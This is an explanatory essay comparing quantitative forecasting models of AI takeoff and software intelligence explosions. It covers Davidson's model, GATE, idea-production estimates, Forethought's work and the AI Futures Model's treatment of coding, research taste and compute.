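The lower limit is the factor from Kwa's simpler model and applies when AI does no more of each automated task than people did. The upper limit applies when AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited and only the remaining human tasks constrain research. With ρ between tasks at −0.5, the exponent is 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies research work by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

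Davidson expected the true factor to be well above the minimum because companies would be willing to pay for many AI researchers. His model also includes a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. These tasks depend on equipment in hardware research and on compute for experiments in software research, so a shortage of either can hold back a project with plenty of labour.

With the default values and no automation, takeoff takes about 12 years in the full model, longer than in the shortcut because the full model includes more delays. Automation reduces this to about five years. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different parameter values, which gave a median of about three years and an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5. For tasks in hardware and software research alone, the median was 4.3 years. Research probably takes longer because he allowed for AI research being easier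 to automate than other work, which would make it pass the 20% mark earlier, when AI is giving less help.

Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. In the median simulation, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is a decade away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, when it is one year away. After that, Davidson expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year.

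A wider gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them slows takeoff but brings full automation forward. If the final requirement stays at 10^36 FLOP and the gap widens from four to six orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^32, so it starts speeding up research much sooner. A forecaster who expects AI to be of little use until just before it can do everything should therefore predict a later date than one who expects a gradual transition, even if they agree on how much compute the last task needs.

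### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

Davidson assumes how fast investment grows, and he describes his treatment of it as hacky. If wake-up came earlier or companies found it harder to raise money, his dates would move without any change in what AI can do. In *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), the amount of investment is an output.

GATE represents the world economy as if one planner ran it. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital such as buildings and machinery. It also divides the available compute between training AI and running it. A computer searches for the plan that gives people the most benefit from consumption over the long run, with later consumption counting for less. The planner gives up some consumption today to buy chips if the resulting AI will produce enough extra output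 later.

The planner can't buy unlimited chips at the current price, because factories and suppliers take time to expand. If x is the amount of compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost with the default settings is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

measured in units of what the whole existing stock would cost at the current price. Adding a quarter to the stock costs about twice the normal price of those chips. Doubling the stock in one year costs ten times the normal price. About 30% of the stock also wears out or fails each year. These costs make the speed of chip production a constraint even when AI is already valuable enough to justify far more spending.

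To work out what AI can do, the model draws a straight line between the logarithm of effective compute and the share of all labour tasks that AI can perform:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(E/E₀) / log(T/E₀)

Here E is the effective compute of the largest run, E₀ is the level at which automation starts to rise, and T is the level at which AI can do everything. The share stays at f₀, 10% by default, while E is below E₀. Erdil and colleagues take T, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's report. The largest run at the start of 2025 was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude below T. They set E₀ at about 10^30.6 FLOP, 45% of the way from that run to T on a log scale.

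From that point, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks automated. A run of 10^33.5 FLOP would automate about 55% of tasks. At this rate, going from 20% to 100% takes about 5.3 orders of magnitude, compared with four in Davidson's model.

The planner can also compensate for a smaller training run by running the AI for longer on a task. With the default settings, a model trained with a tenth of the compute that a task requires can still do the task, but it needs 100 times as much compute to run. This works for training runs up to about 300 times smaller than required, so a run of about 10^34 FLOP could in principle automate everything.

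Replacing one worker on the hardest task would take the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP a year, ten times the model's assumption for the total compute available to run AI at the start of 2025. A company might therefore be able to demonstrate full automation long before it had enough compute to use it.

### Money in place of researchers

The AI Futures Project describes GATE as dividing AI research into tasks, like Davidson's model. The paper's own equations are simpler. Software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to

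I^0.14 · S^(−0.32)

where I is the money spent on software research. Doubling the budget makes software improve only 10% faster, and each doubling of S slows improvement by about 20%. The formula for hardware has the same form. Neither formula distinguishes between human and AI researchers.

AI therefore speeds up research in GATE mainly by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend. If a company replaced its researchers with much cheaper AI, the amount of research in the model would increase only if the budget also rose. Erdil and colleagues argue that total spending becomes a more suitable measure as AI takes over the work, and users can raise the exponent to represent this. But with the default values, the feedback from automated research is much weaker than in Davidson's model.

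GATE also caps software efficiency, and gains slow as efficiency nears the cap. It sets the cap at 10,000 times the 2025 level in its table of parameters but argues for 100,000 times in its text. Software can therefore supply at most four or five of the 10.8 orders of magnitude between the largest training run of early 2025 and full automation. The rest has to come from better chips, more chips and longer thinking. Compute is a tighter constraint in GATE than in the other model.

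The standard version probably makes investment too high. Its planner counts every benefit of research, but a real company captures only some of them and competitors get the rest. The standard version also assumes that the compute needed for full automation is known from the outset. Users can correct for the first problem with a setting that, by default, cuts the planner's expected returns from research to an eighth. For the second, they can add uncertainty to the planning about whether automation will stall before it is complete. Both changes would normally reduce or delay investment.

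### The first dates and why they moved

The headline dates for both models are for automation across the economy, a higher bar than automating AI research. Davidson's simulations gave a median of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, and his best-guess parameters gave 2044. With the same requirements, the biological anchors method gave a median of 2053. The uncertainty was large, with a 10% chance of full automation before 2030 and at least a 10% chance that it wouldn't happen this century.

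Other accounts of the Full Takeoff Model give different dates. Its online description has a median of 2045, while the AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's settings. Davidson found that letting AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer brought his best guess forward by about five years, which may explain the earlier date. The GATE paper presents GATE as a tool for exploring scenarios and gives no date, but the AI Futures Project reports that the model predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters.

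The same group finds that Davidson's model, updated with recent data, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. He had made the deliberately cautious assumption that software efficiency for training AGI doubled every 2.5 years, and noted that a faster rate could bring AGI forward by two to five years. Kwa's estimate for early 2026 is fivefold growth a year, or a doubling about every five months.

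In a rough calculation, the assumed growth rate of effective compute changes the date when Davidson's requirement is met by about 12 years. The largest training run in 2023 used about 3 × 10^24 effective FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude below that requirement. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, his average for takeoff without automation, effective compute reaches the requirement in 23 years, in 2046. At 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, the sum of Kwa's growth rates for compute and software, it gets there in about ten years, around 2034, even if AI never speeds up research.

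The date also depends on the compute requirement. When Davidson lowered his median estimate of the requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, his median date moved from 2043 to late 2033. Combining this lower requirement with Kwa's growth rates in the rough calculation gives 2029. A date in the late 2020s therefore seems to need either a lower requirement or substantial help from automation, while faster input growth alone is enough to reach the early 2030s.

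The update relies heavily on uncertain estimates of software progress. The same estimates would probably bring GATE's date forward too, since that model starts with software efficiency doubling only once a year. The ceiling on software would limit the change.

### The brain as a measure of required compute

The main objection to both models is that they base their final compute requirement on comparisons with biology. Developers may need far less compute than Cotra's central estimate, or far more. Her figure for a person's lifetime of learning is 10^24 FLOP, which is 12 orders of magnitude below Davidson's requirement and less than companies had already used by 2023. GATE lets users choose a requirement from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. Its default also appears to apply a figure for 2020 algorithms to a scale that starts in 2025, which would leave out five years of software progress.

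Experience since 2023 gives some reason to think the default thresholds are too high, at least for research. If effective compute has grown at Kwa's rate since then, the largest run in late 2026 is about 10^28 FLOP, four orders of magnitude less than Davidson's default requires for 20% of tasks. Even if that estimate is 100 times too low, the run would still be short by a factor of about 100, yet Lifland and colleagues have evidence that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic. However, Davidson did expect research to be somewhat easier to automate than other work, and AI may still be far from automating a fifth of the whole economy's cognitive tasks.

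Davidson's defence is that his model depends less on the final requirement than Cotra's did, because AI starts to help long before it can do everything. He compared three cases in which a higher requirement goes with a wider gap:

| Effective compute for all cognitive tasks | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Date from biological anchors | Date from the Full Takeoff Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
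| 10^36 FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Making the requirement a million times as large delays the date by 19 years in the first method and by 12 in the second. The requirement matters even less when effective compute grows faster. GATE's range of eight orders of magnitude corresponds to 16 years of growth at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, but only about seven years at 1.1. This lower sensitivity is a reasonable defence of the method, although seven years is still a wide range when other forecasters expect automated research in 2027.

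The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model also uses effective compute, but it estimates how much full automation of coding would take by extrapolating METR's time horizons instead of comparing AI with the human brain. The group considers benchmark trends better evidence than biology. This method uses evidence of what AI can do, but it again requires deciding how long a task an automated coder must be able to finish.

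A better estimate of the compute requirement wouldn't help if no amount of compute were enough. Davidson assumes that some amount would have been enough with 2020 algorithms, and that all later software progress only reduces that amount. He doesn't account for the possibility that AI needs a new approach, or for a shortage of training data. Erdil and colleagues recognise a similar weakness in their model, which uses a single measure both for techniques that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities and for techniques that make new abilities possible. The same uncertainty applies to whether more effective compute lets an AI work alone.

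There may also be a physical limit on the size of a training run. The GATE paper cites a 2024 analysis by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, which found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. GATE's requirement of 10^36.5 is in effective compute, so better software can reduce the actual computation needed. Even if software reaches its ceiling and AI thinks for as long as GATE allows, the training run would need between 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP, which is within the range where buying more chips may no longer make a larger run practical.

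## Growth models in which the difficulty of finding new ideas decides

In compute-based models, full automation requires larger and larger training runs. Growth models based on ideas instead hold the number of chips fixed and estimate how far AI could improve through software alone once it does all the research. If ideas are the binding constraint, progress could slow even at a company with as many automated researchers as its chips can run, because each discovery makes the next one harder.

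Kwa's formula, S′ = L^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β), shows how this could happen. Suppose automation gives a company 100 times as much research labour overnight, with α at 0.25 and β at 0.5. Software then improves 3.2 times as fast. But the percentage growth rate falls as S rises, and returns to its level before automation once software is ten times as efficient. To keep up the faster pace, the company needs still more labour, which can only come from better software if the number of chips is fixed.

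### Why steady growth takes more and more researchers

Charles Jones published his model in 1995 to explain a similar pattern in the whole economy. Some earlier theories in effect set β at zero, so a constant number of researchers was enough for steady growth. Jones set β above zero. Research still drives growth in his model, but something outside the model, usually a rising population, has to keep increasing the number of researchers. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth.

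Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Between 1948 and 2014, US research input grew by 5.15% a year, or nearly 30-fold in total, while productivity grew by 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives a rough r of 0.27, and their own method gives 0.32. If AI research had an r of 0.3, a hundredfold increase in research labour would produce only a fourfold improvement in software before the pace of improvement fell back to its original level.

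This evidence is weaker than it looks. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted Jones's equation to the same American data and estimated r at about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. The belief that research raises productivity therefore has to rest on other grounds. Research input and productivity rose together so closely that 66 years of data give about as much information for separating the exponents as three independent observations would.

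### The condition for a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is AI improving its own software at an accelerating rate without additional compute. To find out when it would happen, suppose that AI does all the research and compute is fixed. Suppose also that research labour is proportional to software efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with S in Kwa's formula and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

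S′/S = k · S^(α−β)

The constant k includes the fixed compute. As software improves, the growth rate rises if α is larger than β and falls if α is smaller. The ratio α/β is r, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−α) times as long as the one before. The table shows this for three cases in which the first doubling takes a month.

| α | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
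| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 25 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The tenth doubling takes about 16 days with an r of 1.2 and nearly five months with an r of 0.5. Progress slows throughout when r is 0.5, but the company still gets its thousandfold gain in about two years. So a low r doesn't rule out a period of dramatic progress if automation makes the first doubling fast enough.

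In the first case, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 15 months. This is the same geometric series that titotal objected to in the *AI 2027* forecast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) attributes it to the choice of a power law. In one of the paper's alternatives, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of capability. The length of the nth doubling then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and these lengths add up to infinity. AI progress keeps accelerating, but capability remains finite at every date, so evidence that progress would accelerate is not evidence that capability would become infinite by some date.

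The assumption that labour rises in proportion to S is also questionable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* breaks this step into links, each with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms raise AI capability, and greater capability raises research output. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the loop makes one doubling of software efficiency worth e doublings of research labour, the condition for acceleration becomes e · r > 1. The derivation above is the special case where e is 1.

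### Estimates from the history of software

Software research seems to have much higher returns than research in the economy as a whole. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Software | Measure of research input | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | Tests run per day | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
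| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and SAT solvers check whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. The interval for chess was converted from a standard error of 0.15.

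Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish's developers measure how much each new version improves its playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted 255 of these measurements into the extra computing time that would have given the same improvement. They measured research input by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results, gives chess more weight than the other four cases, and treats it as weak evidence against an explosion. However, a count of tests measures experiments, which use compute, at least as much as it measures people's work, so it is an odd measure to use for predicting what would happen if only labour grew.

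For each of the other four, the only measure of output was a single average growth rate covering between 4 and 21 years. The researchers began with a very vague assumption about r, centred on 1 with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it using that growth rate. This narrows the range a lot, but one data point is not enough to check whether Jones's equation fits. The results also depend on which papers count as relevant.

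Two of the output measures also don't quite match the theory. The derivation requires software that lets the same chips do more research, but the computer vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples an AI needs to learn from. A company that needs fewer training examples doesn't automatically get more AI researchers.

Many rough estimates of r are just the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research, as in the calculation for the American economy. For Stockfish, whose efficiency grew by 55% a year while tests grew by 23%, this gives 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full data. The shortcut works if both quantities have grown at steady rates for long enough to settle into balance. Otherwise, it can give an r above 1 when the true value is below 1, or the reverse.

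### Taking growth in compute out of the estimates

A larger problem is that the number of chips grew along with research labour. If researchers made faster progress because they had more chips each year, an estimate that attributes all of that progress to researchers will exaggerate what automated researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI noted that hardware and software had historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

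Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried to correct for this. They first estimated r for language models from the number of published papers and again got a central value above 1. For their second estimate, they used data on OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025, when the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled.

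To combine the two inputs, they gave compute a weight of about two-thirds. This was roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget, on the assumption that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. With natural logarithms of the growth factors, r comes to

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is the return when labour and compute grow together. In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, so under Cobb-Douglas the return must be multiplied by labour's weight of one-third. This lowers the estimates to about 0.3 for language models, about 0.5 for computer vision (from 1.44) and about 0.5 for reinforcement learning (from 1.58). If labour and compute substitute less easily than in Cobb-Douglas, limited compute could stop the explosion whatever the value of r.

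Kwa's parameters give a similar result. At the midpoints of his ranges, α/β is about 0.3, and it exceeds 1 only when total returns and labour's share are near the top of their ranges and β is near the bottom of its range. This result isn't independent support, since he took his parameters partly from other models.

Compute's weight matters more here than any refinement of the statistics. With Ho and Whitfill's growth figures, labour alone gives an r above 1 only if compute's weight is below about 16%. If software efficiency grew fivefold a year, as Kwa assumes for early 2026, the limit would be about 37%. By then AI was probably adding research labour not included in staff counts, so even the 37% limit may be too high.

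The corrected figures may be too low. OpenAI's researchers draw on ideas from universities, where staff and compute have grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including that work would lower the growth rate of inputs and raise r. The OpenAI calculation may also be unreliable because it divides growth rates, a shortcut that produced a large overestimate for chess. Forethought's higher estimate depends on how much a doubling of software efficiency is worth.

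### Forethought's estimates

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought's first study of 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used historical estimates of r like those above to argue that feedback from automated researchers could overcome diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar view but describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

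The second study, by Davidson and Houlden, quantifies the explosion. Their median estimate of r when AI first automates research is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from the computer vision estimate of about 1.4. They raised it because more efficient training can produce smarter AI researchers as well as more of them, and because measures of training efficiency miss improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it because experiment compute would stop growing, and because the difficulty of finding ideas may rise faster than it has in the past.

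These adjustments can be compared with Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute, which lowers the computer vision figure to about 0.5. Returning it to 1.2 would require each doubling of training efficiency to be worth about 2.5 doublings of research labour. That could be true, because an AI that is slightly better at choosing experiments might be worth many copies of a worse one, and a company can use efficient software either to train a better model or to run more copies. Ord regards the standard derivation as something of a lower bound because it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out the option of making each AI more intelligent.

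Ho and Whitfill agree that the number of copies isn't all that matters, since infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact. But they point out that the correction could also lower r, because if the output of research is intelligence instead of efficiency, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. Nobody has good data on how much research a given gain in intelligence is worth, so the 2.5 doublings are hard to defend or dismiss.

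One way around this is to measure the whole loop instead of each link, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does with the ECI. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI has helped engineers, the paper roughly estimates that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, research productivity would grow 2.4-fold at the estimated rate, compared with fourfold at the required rate.

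By this measure, the feedback was too weak in September 2026 for self-sustaining acceleration, though it had been getting stronger. The measure is a better test than the history of chess programs because it concerns the AI systems that companies use for research. It also tests partial automation, in which AI helps engineers write code and people do the remaining steps. The gain per point could rise considerably when AI takes over the last of those steps, or fall if compute limits progress.

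Davidson and Houlden's range includes values of r above and below 1. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a log scale, it has a 58% chance of starting above 1. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes one month, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes less than two months at the top of the range and about two and a half years at the bottom.

Their simulations combine r with the initial speedup from automation, which has a median of 8, and the distance to the limits of software. The estimated chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year is about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years is about 20%. A year of progress means the amount that chips and software together have recently produced in a year, but in the simulated explosion all of it has to come from software.

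The first probability depends less on r than it seems to. If software normally supplies about half of AI progress, making software improve eight times as fast yields four years of ordinary progress in one year, as long as that pace lasts. An r slightly below 1 could be enough for that. Ten years of progress in one year requires either a much larger initial speedup or a pace that keeps increasing, so the lower probability better reflects how likely Davidson and Houlden think a large explosion is.

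### Limits to software and to the speed of each generation

Any r above 1 will probably fall eventually. Training an AI with given abilities presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, and further gains must get harder to find as researchers approach that minimum. Davidson and Houlden model this by making r decline as software nears its limit, but they argue that the limit may be far enough away for a great deal of acceleration to happen first.

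That reply works better for a high r than for their median. Suppose the limit is 30 doublings away, a billionfold improvement, and r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after five doublings, when software is 32 times as efficient as at the start. If it starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for almost 22 doublings, a gain of more than a millionfold. So even a distant limit does little to support a long explosion if r starts only just above 1. Progress would still be fast when the acceleration ended, and would then slow gradually.

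Jones's equation also sets no minimum time for research, so it implies that a company able to add AI researchers without limit could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries must come before others. Jones fitted his model to an economy in which research grew by a few percent a year, so there is little reason to trust it when labour grows by orders of magnitude in a few years. Ho and Whitfill recommend replacing some of these assumptions with experimental data, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

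Retraining also adds a delay. Growth models usually treat software as improving continuously, with each discovery immediately adding to the AI workforce. In practice, many discoveries help only after a company has used them to train a new model. Ord calls the time for each round of discovery and retraining the generation time, and shows that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, even if AI improves by a larger factor in every generation.

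A company can shorten the loop by using some of its efficiency gains for faster training. Suppose a training run takes three months, during which AI researchers make training four times as efficient. The company could train the next model for another three months with four times the effective compute, or for six weeks with twice the effective compute, which would put a somewhat less capable model to work much sooner. Eth and Davidson rely on this kind of trade when they argue that retraining wouldn't prevent an explosion. Retraining does slow the explosion, since the company can't use the same efficiency gain twice, and after a six-week run the AI researchers have had only half as long to find the next one.

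There is also a limit to how much a company can shorten each generation. It could cut a training run from months to weeks and perhaps to days, but tests and experiments take time too, and some may be hard to shorten. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the company can no longer reduce the generation time, which could happen well before software reaches its physical limits.

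## Models that combine coding, research taste and compute

Most growth models represent research as one kind of labour, although a company could automate all its coding and still need people to decide which experiments are worth coding. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, has separate terms for coding labour, research taste and experiment compute, so the binding constraint can change as AI improves. It has 33 parameters. Two months later, Thomas Kwa published a METR model that has eight parameters and is easier to understand.

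Both models use research effort as an input to Jones's equation. The main difference is that Kwa's model has no separate term for taste. This omission has little effect on his predicted date but a large effect on what the model predicts after that date.

### How the AI Futures Model combines the inputs

Kwa worked through the equations with the model's developers and summarised them in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model divides a company's compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running automated coders. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and AI keeps getting more efficient at each task after first automating it. The model assigns human and AI coders to the tasks where they add most. The substitution parameter ρ between coding tasks is about −2, so total coding labour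 depends mostly on the tasks with the least labour.

The next step combines coding labour L with experiment compute C to give the rate at which the company gets through experiments:

X = (a · C^(0.65ρ) + (1−a) · L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is the substitution parameter between labour and compute, with a median of about −0.15, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent of 0.5 is Kokotajlo's square-root rule for converting extra coders into speed, and the exponent of 0.65 gives compute diminishing returns too.

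Research taste, T, then multiplies the result:

S′ = T · X · S^(1−β)

T is the value a company gets from each experiment, relative to what it would get with median researchers. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, has a value of 3.7. AI is on the same scale, and each doubling of effective compute raises its taste by a fixed number of standard deviations. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, and the company's taste is the average of whoever is left. Kwa suspects that this average undervalues the best researchers, who can set the direction for everyone else.

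If compute and labour have equal weight, a hundredfold increase in coding labour makes experiments go 2.9 times as fast, and a tenfold increase in experiment compute makes them go twice as fast. Raising the company's research taste from the median to the 99.9th percentile makes research 3.7 times as productive with no additional compute or coding labour.

Better software raises effective compute, which automates more coding and improves AI's taste, and both speed up the search for still better software.

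### Which input is scarce at each stage

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. Until then, people must do the coding tasks that AI can't, so the main constraint is agents' ability to take over those tasks. The date comes from a capability trend, which was METR's time horizon in the original version. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives. Whichever trend a user picks, the date also depends on growth in chips and staff, and on how much AI already helps with research.

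By default, the S-shaped curve for coding levels off at 105% of tasks, so that AI can do every coding task at some finite level of effective compute.

In the second stage, AI's research taste rises to match the best human researcher's, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher. Code is now plentiful, so compute for experiments becomes the limit. The forecasters are very uncertain how much this limits research, and their 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times. Automated coding alone could greatly speed up research if the true figure is near the top of that interval, but at the bottom it could at most double the pace, and the company would have to wait for better taste or more chips to go faster.

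The length of this stage also depends on how good AI's research taste is at the start. Using his own parameters, Kokotajlo estimated that in May 2030 AI would make coding labour about ten times as fast and would have the taste of a median researcher at an AI company. On that estimate, a company's better researchers would still be choosing its experiments at that point.

Some of the shortage of experiment compute may come from the model's fixed split of chips. Kwa asked why the model doesn't let the company choose the best split, since a company with idle coders and a queue of experiments would presumably move some chips. The developers doubted that their fixed split put chips where they were most useful, but said that they had lacked time to work out the best one and that it was unclear what "best" should mean. For example, a company that wanted to maximize its effective compute by December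 would run only experiments for part of the year and then switch every chip to training, which no real company does.

The third stage runs from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional. In this stage, extra coding ability helps less and less, so progress comes mainly from better research taste and more compute.

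An exchange about *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests that slower compute growth can delay superintelligence after coding is automated. Kwa noticed that changing an assumption about time horizons lengthened the period between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four, even though time horizons have no direct role after coding is automated. Lifland guessed that this period was longer because it started later, when the company's compute would be growing more slowly. He delayed the Automated Coder to around the beginning of 2040 in two different ways, and superintelligence followed four years and two months later both times. He then realised that a delay also flattens the automation curve, so compute may not explain the whole difference, though he still thought it explained most of it.

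### The taste-only singularity

The fastest simulations usually depend on what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Once AI does all the research, AI with better research taste finds better software, which produces AI with even better taste. This loop is a singularity if each doubling of research speed would take less time than the one before, even if the company got no more chips and no further benefit from coding.

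Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With compute fixed, taste is proportional to S^m, so the growth rate of software is

S′/S = k · S^(m−β)

This has the same form as the condition for a software intelligence explosion, with m in place of α. Progress accelerates if m is above β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. At the median values, 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, progress slows down. The ratio m/β, which corresponds to r, is 0.79, while Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2.

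At these values, taste doubles only when software has become about 16 times as efficient, which is four doublings. Each of those takes about 5% longer than the last. The length of each doubling of taste, relative to the one before, is therefore

b = 2^(β/m − 1) ≈ 1.2

or 20% longer. In 38% of simulations b is below 1, so the doublings get shorter. In 17% it is below 0.7, which is roughly the value in the older *AI 2027* model.

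A b slightly above 1 still allows rapid progress. If the first doubling of research speed takes three months, four doublings take about 16 months with a b of 1.2 and just under eight with a b of 0.7. Growth in compute and further improvements in coding, which b excludes, also speed up progress in the simulations. Even so, the median simulation with Lifland's parameters took about five years to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

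The simulations gave a 43% chance that the transition would take less than three years. Lifland thought the simulated transition was too slow and raised the chance to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because a company with abundant labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments.

The value of b depends on three estimates: how much better the top researchers are than the median, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The forecasters originally estimated the second from how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. In August 2026, early results from a taste evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimates of the first two, according to the AI Futures Project.

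Because m is proportional to the product of the rate at which AI's taste improves and the logarithm of the top researchers' advantage, we can work out roughly what the new estimates imply. The table keeps β at 0.315 and assumes that the December value of m came from Lifland's old estimates.

| Estimates | Rate of taste improvement | Value of a top researcher's experiments relative to the median | Each doubling of taste, relative to the last |
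| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland, before the change | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | about 4 | about 10% shorter |

The three forecasters may not share the same β, so the last column is only a guide. But it suggests that ordinary differences of opinion within one group can move the central forecast from slowing to accelerating progress. The 38% figure probably means that progress could either slow or accelerate.

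### Whether taste works as the model assumes

In P-Zero's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If the same held for research in general, the second stage could be very short, because AI would have good taste before it finished automating coding. Halstead also took the result as a sign that the Automated Coder was closer than he had thought.

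Much of research taste is hard to check, though. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced AI safety researchers' judgements of research proposals, concentrating on cases where the researchers agreed. This tests something closer to the choice of research direction. But because the benchmark scores AI by its agreement with people, it can't measure how far AI has surpassed them, which the third stage depends on.

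The model extends the human scale to taste beyond the human range. If three standard deviations multiply the value of an experiment by 3.7, then nine multiply it by about 50. Kwa said he had no idea whether this was right. A developer replied that in a survey with 12 responses, each standard deviation was worth about the same near the top of the human range as over the whole upper half, and advised taking this "with a huge grain of salt". The model also slows the growth of taste as it approaches an assumed limit. Neither point is much evidence about an AI nine standard deviations above the median, since nobody has observed a researcher at that level.

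In the model, taste rises automatically with effective compute. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* raised a more basic objection, arguing that researchers acquire taste by running experiments and seeing the results, or by learning from people who have. On this view, taste also goes out of date because research keeps moving into areas where the old lessons apply less well, so reading every textbook would give an AI a good start but wouldn't keep its judgement current.

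If that is right, a shortage of experiment compute limits taste as well as the number of experiments, which would weaken one of the main ways around a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* mentions improving taste as a way to speed up automated research without adding simulated researchers, and the AI Futures Model relies on it for its fastest transitions. Improving taste could still have this effect, since an AI might learn much more than a person from each experiment. But if the objection holds, m could fall when chips are scarce, and the model has no term for that.

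### Waiting for a training run

In the December version, a better algorithm improved the company's AI as soon as researchers found it. The August 2026 version simulates the training run of the leading model, so a new algorithm improves the AI only after retraining, as in Ord's analysis.

With the median values of m and β, if researchers make software 16 times as efficient and their own taste improves along the way, the growth rate of software falls to 83% of its starting value. If they are still using the old model, it falls to 42%, because the remaining ideas are harder to find and their taste hasn't changed. The company recovers the difference when it starts using the new model, but it doesn't recover the time lost in between.

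The resulting slowdown makes very fast transitions less likely, according to the AI Futures Project. Retraining affects the date of the Automated Coder less, because AI improves more slowly before then and a delay of a few months matters less.

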